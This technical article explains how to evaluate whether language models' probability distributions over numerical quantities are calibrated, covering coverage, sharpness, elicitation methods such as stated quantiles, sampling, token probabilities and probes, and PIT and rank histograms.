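# Verifying whether language models' uncertainty over continuous quantities is well calibrated

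## What it means for a stated distribution to be calibrated

A language model can answer a question about an unknown number with a range or a whole probability distribution instead of a single figure. Such an answer is a *predictive distribution*, a probability distribution over the possible values of the number that the model gives before anyone checks the true value. If the model writes the distribution out in its reply, it is a *stated distribution*. A model's stated distributions are *well calibrated* if, over many questions, the probabilities they give to outcomes match how often those outcomes occur.

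Suppose someone asks a model for a range with a 90% chance of containing Montreal's population in 2027, and it answers 1.75 to 1.95 million. (*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of numerical forecasting, notes that models such as GPT-5.1 give a range for this population even when nobody asks for one.) Once the 2027 count is out, anyone can check whether the range contains it, but it is less clear how to check whether the 90% was right.

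We can't tell from this one answer whether the model's 90% range is calibrated. If the count comes to 1.83 million, the range contains it, but a range that had only a 60% chance of containing the count would also do so more often than not. A count of 2 million would fall outside the range, but a correct 90% range misses one time in ten. With a hundred unrelated questions, if every range really has a 90% chance of containing the true value, about 90 of them will, and the number will seldom differ from 90 by more than six. A result of 60 would be too low to blame on bad luck. The questions need to be unrelated because related forecasts can fail together. For example, a change in a government's immigration rules could make a hundred forecasts of city populations for the same year all wrong.

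### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

The *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF, written F(x), gives the probability that the quantity is at most x. A distribution for Montreal might have F(1.75 million) = 0.05, F(1.85 million) = 0.5 and F(1.95 million) = 0.95. The inverse of this function gives *quantiles*. The 0.95 quantile here is 1.95 million, because 95% of the probability lies below it, and the 0.5 quantile, or median, is 1.85 million.

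Two quantiles bound a *prediction interval*. The interval from 1.75 to 1.95 million leaves 5% of the probability on each side, so its *nominal level*, the probability the model assigns to it, is 90%. *Coverage* is the share of questions for which l ≤ y ≤ u, where l and u are the interval's lower and upper bounds and y is the true value. If 200 intervals with a nominal level of 90% contain 142 true values, coverage is 71% and the model is *overconfident*, meaning that its distributions are too narrow for the errors it makes. Coverage can be low because the intervals are in roughly the right place but too narrow, or because the whole distribution lies off to one side. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents on which recent models' 95% intervals have coverage well below 95%, sorts the misses along these lines.

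Calibration asks for agreement at every level, not only at 90%. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, a test in which models estimate statistics from real datasets, define it as a match between the probability p that a model gives to events and the long-run frequency of those events. So half of the true values belong inside the 50% intervals, and one in ten belongs below the 0.1 quantile. (A chart known as the PIT histogram checks all the levels at once.)

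### Why calibration is not enough

A model can achieve the right coverage with uninformative ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value. Always giving that range would overshoot a target of 90%, but a model could hit the target exactly by giving it on nine out of every ten questions and a range that is certain to miss on the tenth.

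*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares two forecasters in a simulation. Each day, a number μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the day's outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The first forecaster knows μ and states that second distribution exactly. The other doesn't know μ and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, since the two variances add. Over 10,000 days, the first forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and the other's 90.7%. Their coverage was nearly the same, but the first forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the other's were 4.65.

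This narrowness is called *sharpness*. It depends only on the distributions, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. A language model could imitate the second forecaster by answering every question about a country's population with the range that contains the middle 90% of all countries' populations. Its coverage over all countries would be 90%, but its range for Portugal would contain no information specific to Portugal.

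The same simulation includes another forecaster, which Hamill proposed in 2001. A head forecaster assigns each day's task at random to one of three students. One aims half a unit too high, another aims half a unit too low, and the third aims correctly but states a variance of 1.69 when the correct variance is 1. None of the forecasts is correct, yet 89.5% of the 90% intervals contain the outcome. The first two students' intervals cover about 86% of outcomes and the third's about 97%, so the errors nearly cancel. Good calibration over a set of questions therefore does not show that any one answer is correct, which is a reason to check subsets too, for instance large and small quantities separately.

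Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that this simulation has unrealistic features, and Gneiting and colleagues themselves call its forecasters caricatures. But the same difficulty arose with real data when they compared three ways of forecasting the wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, over 5,136 hours in 2003. Coverage of the 90% intervals was between 88.4% and 90.4% for all three, so the farm's operator would have needed another criterion to choose among them.

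Weather forecasters had practical reasons to work this out. They issue forecasts every day and soon see the outcomes, so they collect thousands of forecasts and matching observations. Many of their forecasts come from *ensembles*, in which the weather service runs its computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions and treats the results as a sample from the predictive distribution. Comparing that distribution with a single observed number takes special tools. Gneiting and colleagues describe the aim as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", which means preferring the sharpest forecaster among those that are calibrated.

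Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, add the qualification "on the basis of the available information set". This matters for language models because a model that cannot search the web has less information than one that can, so its wider distributions are not in themselves a fault. Similarly, the forecaster who never looks at the sky does as well as anyone could with the same information.

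One model may be better calibrated and another sharper, which makes them awkward to rank. A *scoring rule* combines a distribution and the true value into one number, here a penalty. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when it reports what it believes. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Under the squared penalty that Brier proposed in 1950, the penalty for reporting a probability q is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. The expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for exaggerating to 0.9. Without the squares, the penalties are 1 − q and q, and the expected penalty is 0.42 for the honest report but only 0.30 for reporting complete certainty. Forecasters can therefore lower their expected penalty under this second rule by overclaiming. The interval score and the CRPS are proper, like Brier's penalty, but apply to distributions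 over numbers instead of yes/no events.

### What the yes/no check misses

Most work on language models' confidence has used questions whose answers are either right or wrong. The usual check is to collect the answers to which the model attached, for example, 80% confidence and see whether 80% of them are right. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call this property conditional calibration. It is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability.

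A model's confidence in a numerical answer has no definite meaning until someone fixes how close the answer must be to count as right. Suppose a model puts a population at 1.85 million with 80% confidence, and the count is 1,853,412. The answer is right with a tolerance of 1% but wrong with a tolerance of 0.1%. Scoring answers as right or wrong also ignores the size of the error. With a tolerance of 1%, answers of 1.9 million and 190 million are equally wrong.

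A question about a threshold, such as whether the population will exceed 1.85 million, avoids the need for a tolerance, but it tests the CDF at only one point. Two models may both assign a probability of 50%, and both may do well on a long run of such questions, even though one has a 90% range of 1.75 to 1.95 million and the other a 90% range of 1 to 2.7 million.

A single yes/no question also fails to detect skew. Incomes, prices and company valuations often call for a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Renda and colleagues explain to models how to specify one. With a median of $30 and a spread parameter of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about $11 to about $82, which is $19 below the median and $52 above it. A symmetric distribution centred on $30 gives the same probability that the value is more than $30. Two distributions can also agree on the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles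 but differ greatly in the worst 1% of cases, which may matter most for a flood or a building budget. Coverage of a 90% interval doesn't detect that difference, so testing the tails requires more extreme quantiles or the whole distribution.

The calibration that a PIT histogram checks also differs from conditional calibration in theory, not only in practice. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that the two are equivalent for yes/no outcomes, but with three possible outcomes a forecaster can pass the PIT check without being conditionally calibrated. In their example, a forecaster always gives the lowest outcome a 50% chance but divides the other 50% in one of two ways. The lowest outcome happens 75% of the time when the forecaster uses the first division and 25% of the time when it uses the second. Pooled together, the forecasts look perfect, yet anyone who noticed which division the forecaster was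 using could bet against it and win. This can't happen with yes/no outcomes because each forecast is a single number, so forecasts with the same number can't differ in any other way.

### Which quantity the distribution describes

Montreal's population at the 2021 census is a known fact, so any spread in a model's answer reflects only what the model does not know, and a well-informed model's distribution can be arbitrarily narrow. Nobody yet knows the city's 2027 population. In the simulation with the two forecasters, even the expert with all the available information faces a variance of 1. Similarly, a model that gives next month's inflation to the second decimal place with near certainty is overconfident, however well informed it is.

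"How tall are American men?" may ask for the average height or for the range of heights among individual men. *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (Fryar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) puts the average for men aged 20 and over at 68.9 inches. Measurements of 7,943 men between 1988 and 1994 show that the 90% range is much wider for individual men than for the mean. The mean was 69.1 inches with a standard error of 0.06, which gives a 90% interval for the mean of about 69.0 to 69.2 inches. The middle 90% of individual men were between 64.4 and 74.0 inches tall.

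Suppose the question asks for the height of one man picked at random, and the model replies with the interval for the mean height. Such intervals will contain the true height about 3% of the time. If the question instead asks for the mean and the model replies with the range of individual heights, coverage over many such questions will be close to 100%. An evaluator who looked only at coverage would conclude that the model was extremely overconfident in the first case and extremely cautious in the second, although both times it gave a good answer to a different question from the one asked.

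*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes inferential uncertainty, which is about an average, from outcome uncertainty, which is about individual results. Only inferential uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, because the standard error of a mean is σ/√n, the standard deviation of individual outcomes divided by the square root of the sample size. In the paper's example, a game of sliding boulders across ice, single slides have a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so 95% of them end between 70 and 130 metres. A thousand slides are enough to estimate the average to within about one metre. People also confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues) found that doctors, data scientists and professors could considerably overestimate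 a treatment's effect when a chart showed them only inferential uncertainty.

Renda and colleagues try to prevent the problem by prompting the model to describe uncertainty about "the population-level parameter, not the variation across individual observations". One of their worked examples is the average height of men in a country, with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. The standard deviation of individual men's heights would be about 7 cm.

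Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, seem to have found a closely related mistake in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked the model to predict the correlation between two columns of a dataset, a number between −1 and 1, and to give a standard deviation as a measure of its uncertainty. The standard deviation was 0.1 in 74% of 2,096 cases, and the resulting 95% intervals covered only 49.1% of the observed correlations. They then gave the model 50 pairs of columns whose names were random strings. The names gave no information about the correlations, so a sensible distribution would have spread over much of the range. GPT-4o predicted a correlation of zero every time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in 46 of the 50 cases.

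They explain 0.1 as the right answer to a different question. If the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured in samples of n rows has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is almost exactly 0.1 for n = 100. When they asked GPT-4o what sample size it had assumed, it answered 100 in all 50 test cases. On this account, the model described the sampling noise around a known correlation and left out its uncertainty about the correlation itself. This last step is weaker than the rest of the argument, because 0.1 and 100 are both round numbers that a model might produce by default, and an explanation given afterwards may not describe how the model reached its first answer. An evaluator can test for the confusion more directly by asking about both the average and a single case, and checking whether the width of the answer changes.

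## How a distribution over a number is obtained from a language model

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words or digits. It has no built-in way to output a distribution over numbers, so an evaluator has to construct one. The evaluator can ask the model to write out the distribution, collect many answers to the same question, or calculate the distribution from token probabilities. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activations, the values it computes while processing the question, can also estimate the distribution before the model writes anything.

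### Intervals at a fixed level

The simplest prompt fixes a confidence level and asks for two numbers. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, for a lower and an upper bound on the answer. The prompt set the confidence level for that interval, from 60% to 95%. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used rough estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Its prompt asks for two whole numbers, L and U, which stand for the interval from 10^L to 10^U, so a reply of 12 and 14 means between one trillion and 100 trillion pennies.

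Two bounds do not specify how the probability is spread inside the interval, and Epstein and colleagues' prompt does not require equal probability below and above it. The range from the 0.01 quantile to the 0.91 quantile is a 90% interval, and so is the range from the 0.05 to the 0.95. An evaluator who treats the bounds as the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles is therefore assuming that the probability outside the interval is split equally.

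The model may also ignore the requested confidence level. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 67% of the time when Bahaj and colleagues asked for 95% and 69% of the time when they asked for 60%. They also found almost no correlation between the level and the width of the interval, but this is weaker evidence, because some answers were in the trillions and such differences in scale could hide any effect of the level. Asking the same question at several levels can reveal the problem, since a 95% interval should be wider than a 60% one.

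### From quantiles to a CDF

A list of quantiles describes more of the distribution. In one OPENESTIMATE prompt, Renda and colleagues ask for the 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 quantiles and explain the outer two in words. The 0.05 quantile, for example, is a value with "only a 5 percent chance the true value is below this". A worked example in the prompt gives quantiles of 280, 350, 420, 520 and 680 thousand dollars for the average home price in a metropolitan area.

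These are five points on the CDF: F(280) = 0.05, F(350) = 0.25 and so on. The simplest way to fill the gaps is to join neighbouring points with straight lines. If x lies between the quantiles x₁ and x₂, whose levels are p₁ and p₂, then

F(x) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (x − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁).

For a price of $450,000, this gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 30/100 = 0.575, a 57.5% chance that the average price is at most $450,000. The same lines also give quantiles that are not in the model's answer. The level 0.9 is three quarters of the way from 0.75 to 0.95, so the 0.9 quantile is three quarters of the way from $520,000 to $680,000, which is $640,000.

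Linear interpolation spreads the probability evenly between adjacent quantiles. In this example the density halves at $520,000, although nothing in the answer suggests a sudden change there. This matters little in the middle of the distribution, where a lognormal curve through the median and the 0.95 quantile gives a cumulative probability of 0.593 at $450,000 instead of 0.575.

Beyond the outermost quantiles there is nothing to join. The five numbers leave 5% of the probability below $280,000 and 5% above $680,000, and the evaluator has to decide where it goes. Three possible assumptions about the upper tail lead to quite different results:

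| Assumption about the top 5% | 0.99 quantile | Chance of more than $750,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it lies at $680,000 | $680,000 | 0 |
| The last straight line continues until F = 1 | $712,000 | 0 |
| It follows the lognormal curve | $830,000 | 2.4% |

Under the first two assumptions, an average price of $750,000 is impossible, though the model's output doesn't imply this. The choice of assumption affects a 99% interval and any score that uses the whole distribution, but not the coverage of the 50% and 90% intervals, because the model gave their bounds directly. Asking for the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles as well would leave less to assume.

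The home-price example also has a flaw. Renda and colleagues tell the model to describe uncertainty about the average, but the example attributes its long upper tail to possible higher prices in desirable areas. That explanation seems to describe differences among homes, so a model that imitates the example might make its distributions too wide.

### Named families and tables of probabilities

If the model names a family of distributions and gives its parameters, the evaluator has a complete CDF and doesn't need to interpolate. Renda and colleagues offer the normal distribution, the lognormal for positive quantities with a long upper tail, and the beta for proportions between 0 and 1. The choice of family determines the tails, whether or not the model's reasoning covered them. It also limits which distributions a model can give. For example, none of the three families fits the value of a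 company that will be worth about $1 billion if a merger fails and about $3 billion if it succeeds.

The lognormal is easy to misstate because its parameters μ and σ describe the logarithm of the quantity. The median is exp(μ), so a median of $30 requires μ = ln 30, or about 3.4. Writing μ = 30 instead gives a median of more than $10 trillion. In their prompt, Renda and colleagues warn the model about this mistake and tell it to calculate exp(μ) before answering.

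Another of their prompts asks for a mean m and a standard deviation s in ordinary units, so the evaluator has to convert them to the parameters of a lognormal, σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2. Their example is the average revenue of small businesses in a region, with a mean of $250,000 and a standard deviation of $150,000, which give a median of about $214,000 and a 95% interval from about $72,000 to $636,000. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the lower end of the interval at −$44,000, which is impossible for revenue.

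This prompt is also ambiguous, because it describes the mean as the model's estimate of the "most likely value". The most likely value of a skewed distribution is its peak, which is about $158,000 in the revenue example. A model that followed the wording literally would report the peak as the mean and shift its whole distribution downwards. But Renda and colleagues found that the choice among their three formats had no consequential effect on the performance of the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o4-mini.

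Asking for a table of probabilities avoids having to choose a family of distributions. The evaluator divides the possible values into ranges and the model gives each range a probability, but the probabilities often don't add up to 1. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for the probabilities that a traveller would choose various airports. Only 40% of 180 replies had totals between 0.95 and 1.05, and the median total for individual models ranged from 0.81 to 1.29. Huang and colleagues divided each probability by the reply's total. This rescaling is harmless if the model got the proportions right, but if the total is below 1 because the model left out some outcomes, rescaling makes the distribution too narrow.

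### Repeated sampling

An evaluator can also ask the model the same question many times, in separate conversations, and treat the answers as a sample. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of the answers then bound a 90% interval. This sampled distribution may differ from the one the model states.

Estimating the outer quantiles takes many calls. Of 100 answers, about five should fall below the true 0.05 quantile of the model's output distribution, but by chance the number can easily range from one to nine. The estimated 0.05 quantile may therefore be closer to the true 0.01 or 0.09 quantile.

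The spread also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Lowering it narrows the sampled distribution without adding information about the quantity, so coverage results are hard to interpret unless the temperature is also reported. Epstein and colleagues propose choosing the temperature by trying values from 0.2 to 1.5 on questions with known answers, but they did not use this method in their experiments because of the cost of sampling.

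Repeated sampling can show little or no spread when one answer dominates. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. It named Chicago O'Hare every time at a temperature of 0.2 and 97% of the time at 1.0. When asked for probabilities instead, it spread them over about 35 airports in a single reply. This experiment used airports rather than numbers, but if a model gave the same population figure in every sample, the resulting interval would have zero width.

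Requesting many answers in one reply would take less compute, but the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so the answers are not independent. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked five models for series of ten answers, each 0 or 1, with specified probabilities. The number of 1s varied too little between series and was usually exactly one.

### Token probabilities

Before each token, a model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. With these, an evaluator can compute the distribution that sampling only estimates. For a model that writes each digit as a separate token, the probability of the answer 123.4 is the product

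p(1) × p(2 | 1) × p(3 | 12) × p(. | 123) × p(4 | 123.) × p(end | 123.4),

where p(2 | 1) is the probability that 2 comes next after the model has written 1. If the six factors are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.0086, or slightly less than 1%. Without the last factor, the result would also include 123.45 and every other number that begins with 123.4.

Unless the answer format is fixed, the first digit gives little information about the number's size, since a 1 can begin 1.5 or 1,000,000. If every answer must be a three-digit whole number, with leading zeros where needed, the first digit divides the range from 0 to 999 into ten equal parts and the second divides each part into ten again. Computing all 1,000 probabilities takes one run of the model for the first digit, ten for the second and 100 for the third. The evaluator can save runs by subdividing only the parts with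 noticeable probability.

*Learning to Shift Numeric Predictive Densities for Uncertainty-Aware LLM Agents* describes a variant in which the evaluator supplies a grid of formatted answers and calculates the model's probability for each. The format must be consistent, because a model may split its probability between "0.5" and "0.50".

Both methods need the probabilities of tokens that the model is unlikely to choose. Many commercial interfaces return no token probabilities, or only those of the most likely tokens, often the top 20. Twenty are enough if each token is a single digit, but many models combine up to three digits in one token, which makes 1,000 possibilities for a three-digit number. If the 20 returned tokens account for 80% of the probability and the evaluator rescales them to add up to 100%, a set of values that seems to have a probability of 95% has only 76%. The missing values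 are often in the tails, so the distribution looks narrower than the one the model computed.

Epstein and colleagues reduced this problem by asking only for the exponent of a power of ten, a small integer, so they needed only the probabilities of the first token. Of the three commercial models they compared, only GPT-4o mini had an interface that returned enough of these probabilities. Some exponents are negative, such as −1 for 0.1. If a model writes the minus sign as a separate token, the first token's probabilities cannot distinguish −1 from −20.

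Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so about 120", the model will write 120 with near certainty, however doubtful the earlier steps were. The token probabilities then describe only the uncertainty that remains after that line of reasoning. Epstein and colleagues express the overall distribution as an average over the lines of reasoning the model might have produced. Estimating that average requires generating the reasoning many times, so using token probabilities no longer saves computation compared with repeated sampling.

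The choice of method also depends on how the model was trained. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, uses token probabilities for base models and stated distributions for instruction-tuned ones. When it compared the two methods, instruction-tuned models scored much better with stated distributions.

### Probes

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, investigated whether the distribution is already present in the model's activations before it writes the first digit. They used *probes*, small models trained to predict a property of a larger model from its activations. If a probe predicts the distribution accurately, one run of the large model can replace a hundred sampled answers.

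Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta that writes each digit as a separate token. They gave it series of 3 to 40 numbers, generated from sine waves, random noise and other functions, and had it produce the next number 100 times for each series. The probe received the 32,768 activations from the model's last eight layers at the end of the series. It predicted the order of magnitude of the next number and then its value on that scale. If it had predicted the number directly, errors on the largest numbers would have dominated the training.

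One set of probes predicted the mean, the median and the *greedy* answer, which the model gives when it always chooses the most likely token. These probes identified the correct order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, their mean squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median, while simple guesses, such as the average of the series, had errors of at least 0.035. The greedy answer was harder to predict, with an error of 0.015.

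Piskorz and colleagues trained another probe to predict seven quantiles of the model's answers, from 0.025 to 0.975. They used the pinball loss, which is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true quantile. The gap between the predicted 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles closely followed the spread of the sampled answers. On new series of the same kinds, the probe's 50% intervals contained between 48.2% and 52.7% of the model's answers, depending on the scale of the numbers. The 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3%, and the 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1%.

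The probe performed worse on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues collected about 45,000 series from 31 real datasets, on subjects such as births and airline passengers. Coverage of the 90% intervals was 88.5% when the training data included other series from the same datasets, but 82.1% on datasets left out of training. Coverage was 67.7% for a probe trained only on the artificial series. They suspect the main cause was the range of magnitudes in the real data, from thousandths to tens of trillions.

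All these figures measure how often the probe's intervals contain the model's own answers, not how often they contain the true next value. Suppose 90% intervals from repeated sampling contained only 60% of the true values. A perfect probe would reproduce those intervals and be just as overconfident, but its coverage in this study would still be 90%. Piskorz and colleagues did compare single predictions with the true next values, though this doesn't test the intervals. The probe's mean squared error was 0.0562, against 0.0555 for the mean of the model's 100 answers, and it did about as well as averaging 20 to 25 answers.

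The probe also learned a slightly trimmed distribution. At each step, the sampling ignored the least likely tokens, which together had at most 5% of the probability, and Piskorz and colleagues discarded any artificial series for which even one of the 100 answers was not a valid number. A probe requires access to the model's activations, which commercial interfaces don't provide, and each new model needs its own probe.

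### Errors that look like miscalibration

Some answers miss the true value because the model expressed its distribution incorrectly, often by using the wrong units. Renda and colleagues warn models that if a question asks for millions of dollars, the answer for $3.5 million is 3.5 and not 3,500,000. If a model makes this mistake on a tenth of the questions and its 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated on the rest, its intervals will contain the true value about 81% of the time. The model will seem overconfident, but wider intervals would not fix the problem. Errors by a factor of almost exactly a thousand or a million are signs of a mistake in expressing the distribution, as are lognormal medians in the trillions.

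Renda and colleagues excluded a small Llama model from their analysis because it misread units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. Bahaj and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out every question whose answer had a unit or a currency symbol. That makes the answers easier to process but removes many of the quantities people ask about.

Quantiles can also *cross*, for example when a model gives 520 as the 0.75 quantile and 500 as the 0.95. No distribution has these quantiles, because a CDF never falls as the value rises. An interval with its bounds reversed contains no numbers, so it always counts as a miss. Epstein and colleagues tell the model to keep the lower bound L no greater than the upper bound U. Sorting the numbers afterwards also produces a valid distribution, but it can hide that the model misunderstood the request. Quantiles of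 a distribution computed from token probabilities never cross, as *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* notes of its own forecasts.

Rounding can raise or lower an interval's coverage. If a model's interval for inflation is 2.7% to 3.4%, rounding to whole percentages gives "3% to 3%", which excludes an outcome of 3.2%. When only whole powers of ten are allowed, intervals can instead be too wide. If a model gives 10³ a probability of 60% and 10⁴ a probability of 40%, no interval has exactly 90% probability. An interval containing only one of these powers has at most 60%, and an interval containing both has 100%.

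Refusals and unreadable replies leave the evaluator with no distribution to check. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions and 72 of its intervals contain the true value. Coverage is 90% if the evaluator drops the 20 unanswered questions and 72% if they count as misses. Dropping them may also make the model look better than it is if it refused the hardest ones. The evaluator's software can also make replies unreadable. Huang and colleagues could at first read only 3 of 20 replies from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, because it mixed the requested data with prose or reached the length limit before finishing. After they improved the software and raised the limit, they could read all 20.

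## Checking calibration with coverage and PIT histograms

Coverage tests a predictive distribution at one level at a time. (Some papers, such as *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (Pernot, 2022), call it the prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP.) A model's 90% intervals can contain 90% of the true values while its 50% intervals contain only 35%. An evaluator with full distributions can check all levels at once by recording where each true value fell in its distribution.

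The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, is F(y), the model's CDF evaluated at the true value y. In the example of Montreal's population, a count of 1.75 million would have a PIT of 0.05, and a count of 1.85 million a PIT of 0.5. A PIT close to 0 or 1 means that the true value lies far out in a tail.

### Why the PIT should be uniform

If F is the true distribution of a quantity Y, the PIT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose that F is continuous and strictly increasing, and take any p between 0 and 1. F(Y) is at most p exactly when Y is at most the p quantile, F⁻¹(p). Therefore

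P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p,

which is what it means for F(Y) to be uniform.

If the distribution for each question is correct, each PIT is uniform, so the whole collection is too, even when the distributions differ from question to question. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that this holds for any forecaster that states the correct distribution given its information, however limited. Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform to Pearson in 1933, and credit Dawid (1984) and Diebold and colleagues (1998) with proposing it as a check on forecasts.

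The PIT has no units, so an evaluator can pool questions about populations, prices and distances. The PIT is also the same whether the evaluator works with the quantities or their logarithms. The range from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ pennies contains the true number exactly when the range from 12 to 14 contains its base-10 logarithm, and the same reasoning applies to every quantile. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) proves this for any strictly increasing transformation. Interval widths do change, as do scores that depend on distance, such as the CRPS.

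### Reading the histogram

A *PIT histogram* sorts the PIT values from many questions into equal bins. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. If the model is calibrated, the bars are level apart from chance variation. The histogram also shows coverage. With 20 bins, the middle 18 count the true values that fell inside the central 90% intervals, and the middle 10 count those inside the central 50% intervals.

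Common faults give the PIT histogram recognisable shapes. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, the outcome is a known number plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is a correctly centred normal distribution. If the forecast's standard deviation is 3/4, too many true values fall in its tails and the histogram is U-shaped. If it is 5/4, too few fall there and the histogram has a hump in the middle. The table gives the expected shares for these and other forecasts of the same outcome.

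| Stated distribution | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Standard deviation 3/4 | 17% | 15% | 17% | 78% |
| Standard deviation 5/4 | 5% | 25% | 5% | 96% |
| Centre 0.5 too high | 22% | 18% | 4% | 86% |
| Standard deviation 2/3 | 20% | 13% | 20% | 73% |
| Centre 1 too high on half the questions, 1 too low on the rest | 20% | 12% | 20% | 74% |

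A sloped PIT histogram indicates bias. If a model overestimates, the true values fall low in its predicted distributions, so the bars are tallest near 0, and if it underestimates, they are tallest near 1. *Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning* (2026) reports a slope for a neural network's estimates of stellar distances and humps for most of the other properties it estimated, a sign that those predicted distributions were too wide.

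Gneiting and Ranjan also summarise the spread in one number, the variance of the PIT values. A uniform distribution has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. A higher variance means the stated distributions are too narrow, and a lower variance means they are too wide. A variance of 1/12 doesn't guarantee a flat histogram, though.

The last two rows of the table show that different faults can produce almost the same histogram. In the first, the model's distributions are a third too narrow, while in the second they have the right spread but are centred too high on half the questions and too low on the rest. Hamill pointed out this ambiguity in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), where he called the second fault conditional bias. Widening every distribution would roughly level both histograms. But if the direction of the bias depends on something the evaluator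 can observe, such as the subject of the question, correcting the centres would restore calibration without widening the distributions.

Errors in the reference values also raise both ends of the histogram, as Hamill noted. If the recorded values in the table's example included normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 13% of them would fall in each outer tenth of even the correct forecast. Unit mistakes have the same effect, since they usually give a PIT of almost exactly 0 or 1. An evaluator who finds a U shape should therefore check the individual answers in the outermost bins before blaming overconfidence.

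### Whole numbers and rounded values

The proof above assumes a continuous distribution. Suppose a model gives a football team a 30% chance of scoring no goals, a 50% chance of one and a 20% chance of two. Then F(Y) can only be 0.3, 0.8 or 1, so it is not uniform even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

The usual solution is the *randomised PIT*. If the team scores one goal, the evaluator draws a random number between 0.3 and 0.8, the values of the CDF just below one and at one. For no goals the range is 0 to 0.3, and for two it is 0.8 to 1. Each range is as long as the probability of its outcome, so the result is uniform if the probabilities are right. In general, the randomised PIT is

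Z = F(y−) + V × (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the probability of a value strictly below y and V is a random number between 0 and 1.

Rounding creates the same problem. A published inflation rate of 3.2% may stand for anything from 3.15% to 3.25%. For a normal distribution centred on 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the CDF rises from 0.31 to 0.69 over that range, but an evaluator who used F(3.2) would get 0.5 wherever in the range the unrounded rate fell. Drawing a number at random between 0.31 and 0.69 avoids this. With a standard deviation of 1, the CDF rises only from 0.48 to 0.52, and the rounding hardly matters.

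Two evaluators who use random draws will get slightly different histograms from the same answers. *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) uses a nonrandom version that spreads each outcome evenly over its range. With ten bins, the one-goal match would add a fifth of a count to each of the five bins between 0.3 and 0.8.

In 2024, Yang proposed another approach, the double PIT, which leaves F(Y) as it is and compares its distribution with the one it would have if every forecast were correct. Resin and colleagues prove that, for whole-number outcomes, a forecaster can pass either the double PIT or the randomised PIT and fail the other, so the double PIT supplements the randomised PIT but doesn't replace it.

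### Ranks among sampled answers

A sampled distribution consists of M answers to the same question, and the equivalent of the PIT is the rank of the true value among them. If the true value behaves like one more draw from that distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks, from below all the answers to above them all. A *rank histogram* counts how often the true value takes each rank. Weather forecasters have used this check since the 1990s for their ensembles, which typically have 20 to 50 members.

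With 19 answers, there are 20 places where the true value can fall, and 18 of them are between the lowest and highest answers, so that range should contain the true value 90% of the time.

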